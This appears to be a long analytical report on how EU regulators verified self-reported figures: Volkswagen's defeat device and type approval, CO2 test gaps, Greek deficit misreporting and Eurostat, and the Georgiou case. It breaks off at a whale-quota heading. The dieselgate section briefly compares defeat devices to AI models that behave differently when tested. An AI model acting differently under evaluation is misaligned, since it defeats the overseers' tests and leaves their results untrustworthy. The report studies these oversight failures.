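National authorities seldom test cars themselves. They accredit technical services, which carry out the tests or watch the carmaker do so, as the European Court of Auditors explains in *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). At the time of the scandal, the carmaker usually chose and paid the technical service, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017). Carmakers part-owned some technical services, and some services also sold carmakers advice on emission tests.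 Most tests took place in the carmaker's own laboratory. A carmaker could put a new model through the test many times before inviting anyone to watch the final run.

The 28 national authorities competed for this work. A maker could apply to any of them, and makers' fees usually covered part of an authority's costs. Witnesses told the inquiry that makers considered speed, price, language, technical expertise and how flexibly an authority interpreted the rules. Many makers chose an authority for reasons of geography or history. Still, a strict authority risked losing customers to a lenient one, while the extra pollution from a lenient approval affected every country where people drove the car.

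Authorities very rarely refused an approval, because a maker that expected a refusal would stop the process. A low refusal rate was therefore poor evidence that the cars were clean. If an authority did refuse, it had to tell the other authorities, but states disagreed about whether the maker could then apply to one of them.

A state with a large car industry had a further reason to be lenient. After the scandal, Germany's authority alleged that some Fiat Chrysler cars contained prohibited software. The Italian authority, which had approved the cars, disagreed. Only the authority that had approved a model could withdraw the approval, so the two states went into mediation. The campaign group Transport & Environment called the national authorities "paralysed by regulatory capture" in *Dieselgate inquiry backs establishment of EU testing regulator*. The Italian dispute fits that description,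 but the two authorities could also have disagreed in good faith about a loosely defined exception in the law.

The effect of the fees is hard to judge. Authorities and technical services denied that the fees affected their independence, and the Commission told the inquiry it had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest. Makers of other regulated products in the EU also pay for their own approvals. In the United States, makers' fees go to the Treasury, and Congress then funds the regulator. Experiments on who pays the auditor are better evidence than the testimony the inquiry heard.

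### Volkswagen's defeat device

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage health. Equipment can remove most of them from the exhaust, but it adds to the car's cost, and some types use extra fuel or a fluid that drivers have to refill. Makers could save on all of this if the equipment worked fully only during the emissions test.

A car's computer could easily recognise the old laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle. Every run followed the same 20-minute, 11-kilometre pattern on rollers, at an average of 34 kilometres an hour and a temperature of 20 to 30°C. A defeat device is a part or software that detects such conditions and weakens the emission controls when they are absent. American regulators found defeat devices in cars in 1995 and in lorries in 1998, and the EU then banned them.

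On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that fully activated the emission controls only during tests. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit. Volkswagen admitted within days that 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software. The US allegations eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles, according to European Sources Online.

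Researchers outside the approval system had found the first evidence. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. In 2014 they reported that two Volkswagens had emitted many times the legal limit. Californian and federal regulators then asked their own questions and ran their own tests. One clue was that the cars emitted more when they began the test cycle warm than cold, although exhaust treatment works better once it is hot. The EPA's request that Volkswagen justify how its emission controls worked led to the admission.

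Volkswagen falsified an input, and the authorities that certified its results relied on a test that could not reveal the fraud. This weakness matters equally for AI models that behave differently when tested.

Other makers' conduct was harder to classify. EU law allowed emission controls to weaken where this was necessary to protect the engine, and every maker that answered the inquiry's questionnaire said it used the exceptions in the law. Some switched controls off when the air was colder than 17°C, just below the test range. Others reduced them after about 20 minutes, when the test would have ended. Experts told the inquiry that cold air can clog systems that recirculate exhaust gas through the engine, so makers had some excuse for switching those off in the cold. But the experts saw no plausible reason to switch off the systems that treat exhaust gas further along the pipe once those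 systems were hot.

When the Dutch authority examined 30 vehicles after the scandal, it found unusual behaviour in 16 and a possible prohibited device in one, a Volkswagen. In French tests, only 4 of 52 vehicles met their limit outside the laboratory. The authorities mostly accepted the makers' explanations or found the evidence inconclusive. Because the exception was vague, they could not easily tell whether a maker had exploited it legally or used a banned device. Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the commissioner responsible for industry, told the European Parliament in April 2018 that the whole industry had "operated in a grey zone".

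### Tolerances in the old laboratory test

Carmakers could lower their official carbon dioxide figures without breaking any law. The EU limits the average emissions of each maker's new cars, as measured in the laboratory. The first target was 130 grams per kilometre for 2015, followed by 95 grams for 2020–21. The old test left many settings open. Some makers disconnected the alternator, adjusted the brakes, or chose favourable tyres and tyre pressures. They could also gain from the weight of the test car and the timing of gear changes. Each choice saved a little fuel in the laboratory but usually none on the road.

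Researchers measured the effect by comparing official values with the fuel use that German drivers recorded on the website Spritmonitor.de. In *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (2026), Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff report that cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4 per cent more CO2 on the road than in the test, and cars registered in 2016 about 37 per cent more. The older ICCT estimates that the EU's auditors used are about three percentage points higher for both years. Drivers who log their fuel may not be typical, but the same kind of driver used the website throughout, so the trend is more reliable than the size of the gap in any one year.

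A constant gap between test and road emissions would have done less harm, because regulators could have allowed for it. If every car had emitted 20 per cent more on the road than in the test, the official figures would still have shown the true rate of progress. But the gap grew, so much of the reported progress was not real. In the figures the auditors used, the official average fell by 52 grams per kilometre between 2001 and 2016, from 170 to 118, while estimated emissions on the road fell by only 17, from 182 to 165.

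### Inflated starting values

From September 2017 the EU phased in a new laboratory test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicle Test Procedure (WLTP). It is longer and faster than the old test and removes some of the old flexibilities. But the change also gave carmakers a reason to report emissions that were too high. The Commission had proposed that average emissions in 2030 should be 30 per cent below a starting point based on new-test results around 2021, so a higher starting point would make the target easier to meet.

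Suppose a maker's cars emit 115 grams per kilometre in the new test. A 30 per cent cut would bring them to 80.5 grams. If the maker declares 120.2 grams, which is 4.5 per cent too high, the same cut brings them only to 84.1 grams. The maker could later stop exaggerating and report a reduction of more than 4 per cent without changing its cars.

In 2016 TNO, a Dutch research organisation, pointed out that a carmaker already on course for its 2021 target could save the new test's flexibilities for later. In July 2018 the Commission's scientists found signs that something similar was happening. For 114 vehicles approved since September 2017, makers had declared values about 4.5 per cent higher on average than those measured in the test, and the largest difference was 15 per cent. Two commissioners reported the result to the Parliament and the national governments. The same month, Transport &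 Environment released internal documents containing a warning about an inflated starting point for the 2025 and 2030 targets. Agence Europe covered the documents in *'Dieselgate'*.

The exaggeration was uneven. A later study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Impact of WLTP introduction on CO2 emissions from M1 and N1 vehicles* (2020), found that the declared value was less than 5 per cent above the measured one in about seven in ten of the vehicle families examined. A maker could also have an innocent reason to declare a slightly high value, which is to leave a margin in case production cars perform a little worse than the prototype.

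The German carmakers' association replied that reporting higher emissions would be counterproductive, because its members had to reach 95 grams by 2021. That would have been right under a single test, but during the changeover each car had a value under both the old test and the new one. The ratio between a maker's two averages in 2020 would set its target under the new test. The Öko-Institut, a German research institute, explained in *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* that makers could tune gear changes and engine controls to get low values in the old test and high values in the new one.

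The Commission's main remedy was to calculate the starting point from measured values instead of declared ones. It also promised to clarify the test conditions, because otherwise a carmaker could still have raised the measured value by its choice of settings. The Commission could correct the baseline early because it had measurements to compare with the declarations. Reviewers of the Kyoto logging forecasts had no comparable measurements until years later.

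### What the states and the Commission knew

The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in December 2015. The committee could not compel witnesses to appear, and most national ministries cooperated poorly. It also accused the Commission of deliberately delaying documents. Even so, it collected a large record of hearings, questionnaires, minutes and internal emails, and the full Parliament voted on its recommendations in April 2017.

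The committee concluded that the Commission and the responsible national authorities had known since at least 2004–2005 that diesel cars emitted much more nitrogen oxide on the road than in the laboratory. The Joint Research Centre began testing cars on the road with portable instruments in 2007. By 2010 it had found average emissions of two to four times the legal limit, and up to 14 times on some stretches of driving. It presented these results to the member states that November and published them in early 2011. Between 2000 and 2015 the EU cut its nitrogen oxide limit for diesel cars from 500 to 80 milligrams per kilometre, but emissions on the road hardly changed.

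Most officials and outside experts thought the gap arose because the test was unrealistic and makers tuned their cars to pass it, so knowing about the gap did not mean knowing about the fraud. Their explanation was largely true, which may be why it discouraged further questions. No national or EU authority searched for defeat devices before September 2015.

Some people in the Commission had seen stronger hints. In April 2012 a Joint Research Centre scientist emailed colleagues about a diesel car that met its emissions limit only between 20 and 30°C. An official in the industry department replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating". Two senior officials later said that nobody had told them about the email. In 2013 the centre published a report that discussed the possible use of defeat strategies.

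In its *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution of 4 April 2017*, the European Commission replied that the centre's reports of 2011 and 2013 had contained no specific concerns or concrete evidence about defeat devices. The committee had already rejected this defence in its report, on the grounds that "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought". The email was a good reason to test that car again under other conditions, but nobody in the Commission ordered this. The email does not prove that anyone knew of an illegal device, because a maker could tune a car to the test without one.

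Several governments also worked to weaken the remedy, a road test for nitrogen oxides that the Commission wanted to add. National officials had to approve the test in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. Italy, Spain, France, Slovakia, Romania and Hungary prevented the majority needed to vote on the first part in March 2015, which delayed it by two months. The committee of inquiry attributed part of the longer delay to pressure from industry and governments' wish to spare carmakers after the 2008 financial crisis.

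The states then negotiated over the conformity factor, which is multiplied by the legal limit to give the amount a car may emit in the road test. Portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones, so some margin was reasonable. The Commission proposed allowing 128 milligrams, or 1.6 times the limit of 80. Eleven states, including Britain, France, Italy and Spain, strongly opposed its more ambitious proposals. In October 2015, a month after the Volkswagen scandal broke, the technical committee settled on a temporary factor of 2.1, or 168 milligrams. The inquiry found that the agreed factors went beyond measurement error and had no technical justification. Some states had also taken one position in public and another in the technical committee.

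### How the authorities defended themselves

Authorities told the inquiry that the law required only that a car pass the laboratory test. Their reading had some basis, because the regulation required cars to meet the limits "in normal use" without defining the phrase or providing a test for it. But the ban on defeat devices was a separate and explicit duty. The standard test could not detect these devices, so an authority that ran only that test could not enforce the ban.

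Several authorities said they had no method for finding defeat devices. They had no access to the source code of the engine software, and experts agreed that searching it would be impractical. A simpler way to look for suspicious behaviour was to vary the temperature, the length of the test or the starting condition of the engine. EU law did not forbid extra tests, but they would have cost a technical service money and might have put its relationship with the carmaker at risk.

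The authorities also lacked information. Until 2016, carmakers, unlike lorry makers, did not have to disclose the strategies their software used to adjust emission controls. Commission representatives said they had left this duty out of the rules for cars because they thought defeat devices would be too expensive to develop. But no authority had asked carmakers for the information. Some authorities and governments complained that the engine-protection exception was unclear, but no state had asked the Commission to clarify it before the scandal.

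After September 2015, Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the Netherlands ran extra tests of kinds they had not run before. This is the best evidence against the claim that they had lacked the means. Ireland, Romania, Luxembourg and Malta, which had also approved vehicles, had run no extra tests by the time the committee reported. *See, hear, speak no evil*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, compared the authorities to the three wise monkeys. The committee found that states had contravened their duty to monitor and enforce the ban, and it treated several other failings as maladministration. Its case did not depend on any authority having known about Volkswagen's software.

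Penalties also came mostly from elsewhere. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and a civil penalty of $1.45 billion. By early 2019 no EU state had penalised a maker for breaking the type-approval rules. Volkswagen agreed to pay €1 billion to Lower Saxony, and Audi €800 million to Bavaria, but these payments were for unfair economic advantages and poor supervision. In December 2016 the Commission opened proceedings against Czechia, Greece and Lithuania for having no proper system of penalties, and against Germany, Britain, Spain and Luxembourg for not penalising Volkswagen.

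### The reform of 2018

From September 2017, the EU required new models to pass an emissions test on public roads, measured with portable instruments. Makers also had to declare how their software adjusted the emission controls, and Commission guidance encouraged authorities to run surprise tests. These changes made test conditions harder to predict. However, a car can still meet the limits within the range of conditions the road test allows and pollute more outside it, for example below −7°C or when someone drives aggressively.

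A new regulation on type approval, which took effect in September 2020, added checks on cars already in use. Each state must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, with a minimum of five, and at least a fifth of these checks must cover emissions. The auditors calculated that the Netherlands, with about 455,000 new vehicles in 2016, would have to check only 11 vehicles, 3 of them for emissions. Authorities must also test some of the models they approved themselves, which the Commission expected to mean about five models a year in France, Spain or Luxembourg. The Joint Research Centre planned to test another 40 to 50 models a year, about as many as the American EPA had been testing.

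The Commission can now retest cars, order recalls across the EU, and suspend or withdraw a national authority's approval. For the first time, a reviewer outside the approving state can overrule its decision. The Commission can also fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle if the member state has not already fined them, and it assesses how the national authorities work. Two authorities from other states may examine how an authority supervises its technical services, but states can avoid this peer review by giving the supervision to their national accreditation body. Environmental groups and other recognised third parties can test cars too, but the portable equipment alone costs around €80,000.

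The reform left some of the old competition in place. Carmakers can still choose their approval authority, and the Commission confirmed in its reply to the inquiry that they would remain free to choose their technical service from those the authority had designated. A lenient authority now runs more risk of being overruled, but the reform falls short of the claim made by Daniel Dalton, who steered the regulation through the Parliament. He said that together with the road tests it would ensure that a future scandal "can't happen", as EUbusiness reported in *After Dieselgate* (2018).

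The committee of inquiry had wanted to go further and create an EU agency, which supporters hoped would be less exposed to pressure from national carmakers. When the Parliament debated the type-approval reform, the Socialists and Greens proposed an agency. Four other political groups opposed it, arguing that it would add delay and bureaucracy while leaving the final decision with the Commission. The regulation created a forum where national authorities exchange information, but no agency.

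### The road gap since the reform

The road test did reduce nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesels. By November 2018, makers had certified 463 diesel types that emitted no more than 168 milligrams per kilometre in the test. Earlier diesels built to the two most recent standards had averaged about 800 and 450 milligrams on the road. Governments had less success with cars already sold. Volkswagen recalled more than 8 million vehicles in the EU, mostly for new software, but automobile clubs that tested nine recalled cars found that their nitrogen oxide emissions had fallen by an average of only 25 per cent.

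The new laboratory test brought official carbon dioxide values closer to on-road emissions, but the gap soon began to widen again. The ICCT (2024) found that cars registered in 2018 emitted 32.7 per cent more on the road than official values under the old test and 7.7 per cent more than those under the new one. It estimated that the gap under the new test had reached 14.1 per cent by 2022. A more recent analysis of the drivers' website found a smaller gap for 2021–2023, but it also found that the gap was growing.

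Better data now come from meters that record fuel use and distance, which new cars have had to carry since 2021. The latest dataset from the European Environment Agency covers 9.9 million cars and vans registered from 2021 to 2024. Makers collect most of these readings but have to show that the meters are accurate, and member states have also collected readings since 2023. In the table, conventional cars include hybrids that cannot be plugged in, and each figure is the percentage by which road emissions exceed official ones. The 2024 figure comes from Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* (2026), and the others come from the ICCT's studies.

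| Cars registered in | Laboratory test | Conventional cars, drivers' records | Conventional cars, on-board meters | Plug-in hybrids, on-board meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 4% | – | – |
| 2016 | Old | 37% | – | – |
| 2018 | New | 8% | – | – |
| 2021 | New | 11–12% | 18% | 265% |
| 2023 | New | 11–12% | 19% | 401% |
| 2024 | New | – | – | About 500% |

The Commission's own first figures were somewhat higher for petrol cars. It reported a gap of 23.7 per cent for petrol cars registered in 2021 and 18.1 per cent for diesels, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. The jump in the table comes from the switch from drivers' records to on-board meters, so it does not mean cars became worse in 2021.

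Official figures still overstate the fall in emissions. Díaz and colleagues calculate that the official average for new cars fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 15 per cent. Electric cars account for almost all of the real improvement. Among cars with an exhaust, official emissions fell by 16 per cent and estimated on-road emissions by 1 per cent.

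Plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine and a battery that drivers can charge, made up 9.7 per cent of new cars in 2025, according to provisional figures from the European Environment Agency. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on the road, against an official figure of 24, according to Transport & Environment. Conventional cars emitted 169 grams. Transport & Environment campaigns for electric cars, but its figures come from on-board meters in about 220,000 vehicles, and results for earlier years from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) show the same trend.

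Most of this gap comes from one parameter, the utility factor, which is the share of driving that the rules assume people do on battery power. If a car emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre on its engine, a utility factor of 75 per cent gives an official value of 40 grams, while a factor of 25 per cent gives 120. The blogger LeRaffl (2026) uses this example in *Good on Paper* and also shows how much a lower official value can save makers. A maker pays €95 per registered car for each gram by which its average exceeds its target, so one that registers a million cars and misses by 5 grams owes €475 million.

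The meters show that the assumed share of electric driving is far too high. As a rough check, suppose that a plug-in hybrid emits 169 grams when running on its engine, like a conventional car, and nothing when running on its battery. The official 24 grams would then mean that people drive 86 per cent of the distance on electricity, while the measured 145 grams would mean 14 per cent. The true share may be higher than 14 per cent, because plug-in hybrids are heavy and their engines sometimes run even when the battery has charge.

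The EU lowered the factor in 2025 and planned to lower it again for new models from 29 November 2026. Carmakers lobbied against the second cut. According to Potter's *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*, the Commission proposed on 28 November to keep the 2025 values until 2030 "to maintain continuity and consistency" and reduce paperwork. The freeze would cover plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. From 2030, the rules would use real driving data for models that qualify. The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where national governments negotiated the conformity factor in 2015, is due to vote on the proposal on 8 December 2026.

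## Greek deficit figures and the powers of Eurostat

A state produces its own deficit figures, which describe its own conduct, whereas carmakers supplied most of the figures that Europe's approval authorities certified. Greece had to admit in 2004, and again in 2009, that it had badly understated its deficit. The European Commission concluded that part of the second understatement was deliberate, which makes this a much clearer case of falsification by a state than forest accounting.

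### How the EU measures a deficit

A government runs a deficit when it spends more in a year than it takes in. EU states have agreed to keep theirs within 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the economy produces in a year. A state above the limit can enter the excessive deficit procedure, in which the other governments press it to cut spending or raise taxes. A country also had to meet the limit to adopt the euro.

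Every state computes its deficit under the European System of Accounts, whose rules determine which bodies count as part of government, when a bill counts as spending and which payments are excluded. If a public hospital receives medicines in 2008 and pays for them in 2010, the cost belongs to 2008. A loan or a purchase of shares does not add to the deficit, because the government gets an asset in return.

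These rules leave room for judgement. Suppose a government puts €100 million into a tram company. If the company is likely to earn a return, the payment counts as a purchase of shares and the deficit stays the same. If the company will go on losing money, the payment counts as a subsidy and adds €100 million to the deficit. The government makes the initial classification.

Twice a year, each state sends its figures to Eurostat, the Commission's statistical office. Eurostat checks and publishes them, and it can attach a reservation, a public note that it doubts them. Besides questioning Greece's figures, Eurostat declined to validate Italy's in March 2005.

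### The revisions of 2004

In March 2004 Greece reported a deficit of 1.7 per cent of GDP for 2003. In September it revised that figure to 4.6 per cent and raised its reported deficits for 2000 to 2002 by more than two percentage points each. Eurostat had been questioning the figures, and the government that took office that spring had ordered an audit of the public finances.

Military equipment accounted for the largest part of the change, as much as 1.9 per cent of GDP in 2000. According to the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010), the Greek authorities had recorded only a small part of the deliveries, which were confidential, despite having claimed to have full information on them. They had also overestimated the surplus of the social security funds by €2.8 billion over three years, using an old survey and fragile assumptions.

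Another error came from the share of taxes that Greece assumed would go unpaid. Greece counted the taxes people owed and then subtracted this share. Eurostat found in 2003 that the share was unrealistically low, so Greece had been counting revenue it would never receive. Eurostat made it switch to a method based on the cash it received.

Eurostat's *Revision of the Greek Government Deficit and Debt Figures* (2004) extended the corrections back to 1997. The corrections raised the deficits for 1997–2003 by an average of 2.1 per cent of GDP, to more than 3 per cent in every year, according to BBC News' *Greece warned on false euro data*. The other governments had used the 1999 figures when they admitted Greece to the euro.

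Further corrections had raised the reported deficit for 2003 to 6.2 per cent of GDP by April 2007. It fell to 5.6 per cent that October, mainly because Greece had raised its estimate of GDP by nearly a tenth. The same change reduced the debt ratio for 2003 from 107.8 to 97.9 per cent without any repayment of debt.

### The deficit for 2009

In spring 2009 the Greek government expected a deficit of 3.7 per cent of GDP for that year. A new government, elected in early October, raised the forecast to 12.5 per cent. The Council of the EU, where member states' ministers meet, used 12¾ per cent in a decision published on EUR-Lex in 2010. Greece reported 13.6 per cent in April 2010 (ForexLive, 2010), and the figure was corrected to 15.4 per cent that November. Later revisions have changed it only slightly.

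The rise from 3.7 to 15.4 per cent was not all concealment. The first figure was a forecast for a year still in progress, and Eurostat did not examine forecasts. The economy was also shrinking, and the old government had overspent in an election year. The figures for 2008 are better evidence of misreporting, because that year was already over. Greece reported a 2008 deficit of 5.0 per cent in April 2009, 5.6 per cent on 2 October and 7.7 per cent on 21 October.

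The last of these revisions brought the total change to €6.3 billion. The Commission judged, item by item, whether each error was deliberate. The table lists the main items.

| Item | Added to the 2008 deficit (€ million) | Commission's judgement in January 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital debts added on 21 October | 2,500 | Wrong method |
| Transfer to an electricity company's pension fund | 710 | Major doubts about the revision |
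| Tax revenue | 650 | Probably an estimation error |
| Social security and local government | 600 | Explanation insufficient |
| Interest on government debt | 450 | Deliberate misreporting |
| Money from closed off-budget accounts | 300 | Deliberate misreporting |
| Loan to a state privatisation body | 230 | Probably an error of method |
| Guarantees that the state had to honour | 218 | Unwillingness to follow the rules |
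| Payments from cancelled swaps | 210 | Deliberate misreporting |

The three items marked as deliberate come to €960 million, about 15 per cent of the total revision. All three came from the General Accounting Office, part of the finance ministry. The office had counted as revenue money that the state moved between its own accounts. By April 2009 it also knew how to treat the swap payments correctly, but it did not do so until 21 October.

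The interest figure is harder to interpret. The office's debt division had worked out in March that the correct adjustment was €495 million, but the office gave the statisticians €45 million and repeated that figure on 2 October. The Commission classed the misreporting as deliberate, although the missing digit could be a typing error.

The national statistical service also altered figures. Its survey showed about €3.3 billion of unpaid hospital bills for 2005–2008, but it recorded only €2.3 billion. On 2 October it changed the adjustment for EU grants, which lowered the 2008 deficit by €186 million. It cited new information, but the agency that handled the grants said its data had not changed. The Commission judged both cases to be deliberate misreporting.

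Some of the pressure was to raise the figures. The €2.5 billion of hospital debts, the largest item in the table, went into the 2008 figures on the finance ministry's instructions. The statistical service objected because nobody knew the true total or had grounds for assigning it all to 2008. A new government has an obvious reason to charge old bills to its predecessor's last full year, though the Commission did not allege that motive. A reviewer looking only for understatement would have missed this.

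### Currency swaps

Greece had also used currency swaps to reduce its reported debt. In a currency swap, two parties agree to exchange payments in different currencies, such as dollars and euros. In 2001 Greece made such swaps with the bank Goldman Sachs at exchange rates that differed from market rates.

Suppose a state owes dollars worth €11 billion at the market rate, and a bank agrees to an exchange rate that values the debt at only €10 billion. The state reports €1 billion less debt but must make higher payments to the bank later, so the bank has in effect lent it €1 billion. The Greek contracts lowered reported debt by about €2.4 billion.

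The accounting rules of the time required states to value swapped debt at the contract rate, so the original deal was close to permitted exploitation of the rules. Greece's failure to tell Eurostat about it was more serious. In April 2010, ForexLive quoted an EU official as saying that the swaps were "not in the numbers yet".

### Deliberate misreporting and weak institutions

The Commission attributed the false figures partly to poor statistical methods and partly to the way the Greek state was organised. Offices exchanged some figures by telephone, with no written record. It was unclear who was responsible for which number, and the statistical service was not independent of the finance ministry. In November 2009, Greek officials agreed with Eurostat that this arrangement could not protect the figures from political interference.

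Weak institutions make deliberate misreporting easier. If nobody signs for a number, a minister can change it without leaving evidence. The Commission could seldom tell who had wanted a false figure, although it could identify the office that had sent it.

The most direct evidence of interference came from the head of the statistical service. In October 2009 he repeatedly contacted Eurostat to say that officials had told him to hold back new figures until after a meeting with the minister. He said he was then told to send the revised figures despite any objections from his service. His complaint concerned the 21 October notification, which raised the deficit, so it shows that ministers could influence the figures but does not explain the earlier understatement.

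### Why the warnings had no effect

Eurostat repeatedly suspected Greek figures, and between 2005 and 2009 it attached reservations to them five times, more often than for any other state. Greece was also the only country to receive its methodological visits, inspections of how a state compiles its figures. The visits uncovered errors. In 2008, for example, they led to an increase in the reported deficit for 2007 from 2.8 to 3.5 per cent.

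But Eurostat could not audit the accounts behind the figures. After the revisions of 2004, the Commission asked for powers close to those of an auditor, including regular visits to all states and a general right to information. In 2005 the member states, whose own figures Eurostat would have checked, agreed to much less. Visits were to remain exceptional and "should not go beyond the purely statistical domain".

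In April 2009, Eurostat asked about the debts of Greek hospitals, and the Greek authorities replied with documents from the health ministry certifying the reported amounts. Eurostat had no power to inspect the hospitals' books, so it accepted the documents and validated a deficit of 5.0 per cent. The Commission later conceded that this decision did not appear to have been appropriate.

The system relied on states cooperating in good faith, and the regulation did not provide for fraud. Greece agreed to an action plan and carried out most of it, but the plan covered statistical methods. The Commission admitted that even full compliance would not have prevented the deliberate misreporting of 2009. The Commission had opened a legal case against Greece in 2004 but closed it in 2007 because Greece had addressed the specific complaints.

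The Commission was partly explaining its own failure, and it had an interest in blaming its lack of powers. In December 2004 it had been more self-critical, acknowledging shortcomings in Eurostat's work, according to European Sources Online. In 2010 it claimed only that stronger powers would have reduced the risk, not that an audit would have caught everything. Eurostat's reservations also did Greece little harm, since investors went on lending to it at nearly the same interest rates as to Germany for most of this period.

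### The new powers and the first fines

In July 2010 the member states gave Eurostat much of the power they had refused it in 2005. It can now visit every state regularly. Where it sees a significant risk, it can inspect the accounts of public bodies at every level of government, along with the records behind them. Greece, soon subject to the new rules, sent its corrected figures on 10 November 2010 after a methodological visit, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

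A second regulation, in 2011, introduced fines for euro-area states that misreport their deficit or debt. The Commission investigates, and the Council decides whether to impose a fine of up to 0.2 per cent of the state's GDP. The Council can fine a state for serious negligence as well as for intent, which makes a case much easier to prove because investigators do not have to show that the misreporting was deliberate. The rules did not apply to Greece's earlier misreporting.

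The first fine concerned the Spanish region of Valencia, which had left health spending out of its accounts for years. Spain corrected its national figures in May 2012. The Commission found that the region had been seriously negligent, and in July 2015 the Council fined Spain €18.93 million. Spain challenged the fine at the EU's Court of Justice and lost in 2017.

The finance department of the Austrian state of Salzburg had speculated in financial contracts and misreported the state's debt. The affair became public in December 2012. Austria's statistical office knew of the problem by then but did not tell Eurostat until October 2013. In May 2018 the Council fined Austria €26.82 million.

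These fines were small. Valencia's omissions had lowered Spain's reported deficit for 2011 by about €1.9 billion, and the fine was 1 per cent of that amount. The legal maximum would have been around €2 billion. A national government that expected to be caught might still consider such a fine worth paying. The public finding of fault may be a stronger deterrent than the fine itself, because it can embarrass a government and worry its lenders. The fines also give national governments a reason to check their regions, because the state pays for a region's negligence.

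Neither fine is much evidence of how well Eurostat can detect fraud, since both affairs were exposed within the countries concerned. The Council has not yet fined a state for figures that its central government falsified.

### Research on creative accounting

Economists have looked for signs that other governments also hid deficits. One method is to compare the deficit with the change in debt. If a state reports a deficit of €10 billion and its debt rises by €15 billion, the other €5 billion must have come from something the deficit does not count. Economists call this difference the stock-flow adjustment.

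Such a difference can have many innocent causes. A government may have borrowed to build up its cash reserves, or a fall in its currency may have made its foreign debt more expensive. But these causes should not depend on whether the state is close to an EU limit. Creative accounting would be more common near the limit, because a government there gains most from recording a subsidy as a purchase of shares.

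Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff tested this in *What do deficits tell us about debt?* (2006), using data from EU states before and after the fiscal rules took effect. They found that under the rules, governments used stock-flow adjustments in place of reported deficits. Governments did this most for the part of the deficit caused by recessions, when cutting spending is most painful. In *It Isn't Just about Greece* (2014), James Alt, David Lassen and Joachim Wehner found that elections also encouraged such accounting where budgets were less transparent.

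This is good evidence that the rules changed how states recorded their spending, but it cannot show that any particular transaction was improper. Much of what these economists detected was probably exploitation that the rules allowed.

A different approach is to check the first digits of the figures. In many large collections of figures, the share that begin with the digit d is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30 per cent for 1 and 5 per cent for 9. This pattern is called Benford's law. People who invent numbers tend to spread the digits more evenly, so auditors use the law to decide which accounts to examine.

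Bernhard Rauch and colleagues applied the test to economic data that states had sent to Eurostat. In *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011), they reported that Greece's figures deviated from Benford's law more than those of any other euro state. The Greek misreporting was already public, so the result does not show that the test would have given a useful warning. Belgium's figures also fitted poorly, though no comparable scandal had emerged there.

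The test also misses much of what Greece did, because an official who leaves out a real hospital bill or moves a real payment into the wrong category has not invented any digits. A poor fit can result from rounding or from the kind of data collected, so the test can help a reviewer decide where to look first but cannot prove that anyone lied.

### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

In 2010 Greece replaced its statistical service with a new authority, ELSTAT, which was meant to be independent of the finance ministry. Its first president was Andreas Georgiou, an economist who had worked at the International Monetary Fund. He produced the figure of 15.4 per cent, and Eurostat published it without a reservation.

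Greek prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into Andreas Georgiou in September 2011. The gravest accusation was that he had inflated the deficit and so pushed the country deeper into austerity. The courts cleared him of it twice, but higher judges annulled both decisions. The courts cleared him for a third time in 2019, according to Xafa (2025) in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*.

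A separate charge of breach of duty lasted longer. Georgiou had sent the corrected figures to Eurostat without a vote by ELSTAT's board. A court acquitted him in 2016, but he was tried again in 2017 and received a suspended two-year sentence, according to the American Statistical Association's *Georgiou Requests Reopening of 'Violation of Duty' Case*.

A vote may let colleagues catch one official's mistake, but a board can also vote for a convenient number. The European Statistics Code of Practice makes the head of a statistical office solely responsible for its methods and for what it publishes. The International Statistical Institute (ISI, 2025) said that Georgiou had followed the code's principle of professional independence, so he was convicted in Greece for following the European standard.

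Georgiou also faced slander cases over his public defence of the corrected figures. He received a one-year sentence, which the Supreme Court later annulled on technical grounds (American Statistical Association, *Tentative Justice Won for Greece's Georgiou*, 2021). He lost a related civil suit in 2017. The Supreme Court annulled that judgment in May 2023, and he planned to seek a retrial (American Statistical Association, 2023).

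ELSTAT's legal independence and Eurostat's approval of its figures did not protect the person who signed them. Nobody has measured whether the prosecutions made other statisticians more cautious, but years in court can deter an official even if acquittal is likely. A national AI assessor who published an unwelcome estimate could face the same risk. Bruegel's *The European Union must defend Andreas Georgiou* argues that the EU should consider reforming its statistical framework because of the case.

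In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Georgiou's trial for breach of duty had been unfair. In 2025 the Greek Supreme Court agreed to reopen the case. It has since annulled the conviction, fifteen years after the investigation began, according to *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (Il Sole 24 Ore, 14 September 2026).

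## Norway's whale quotas and the choice of one parameter

Greece supplied false inputs to improve its deficit figures, but in the dispute over Norway's whale quotas the inputs are largely sound and the disagreement is about a single parameter. Norway calculates its quotas with a method that scientists developed for the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whaling under a 1946 convention, but it sets this parameter to a less cautious value than the Commission chose. According to the Norwegian government, this made its quotas in 2004 about twice as large as they would have been with the Commission's value.

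### How the procedure sets a catch limit

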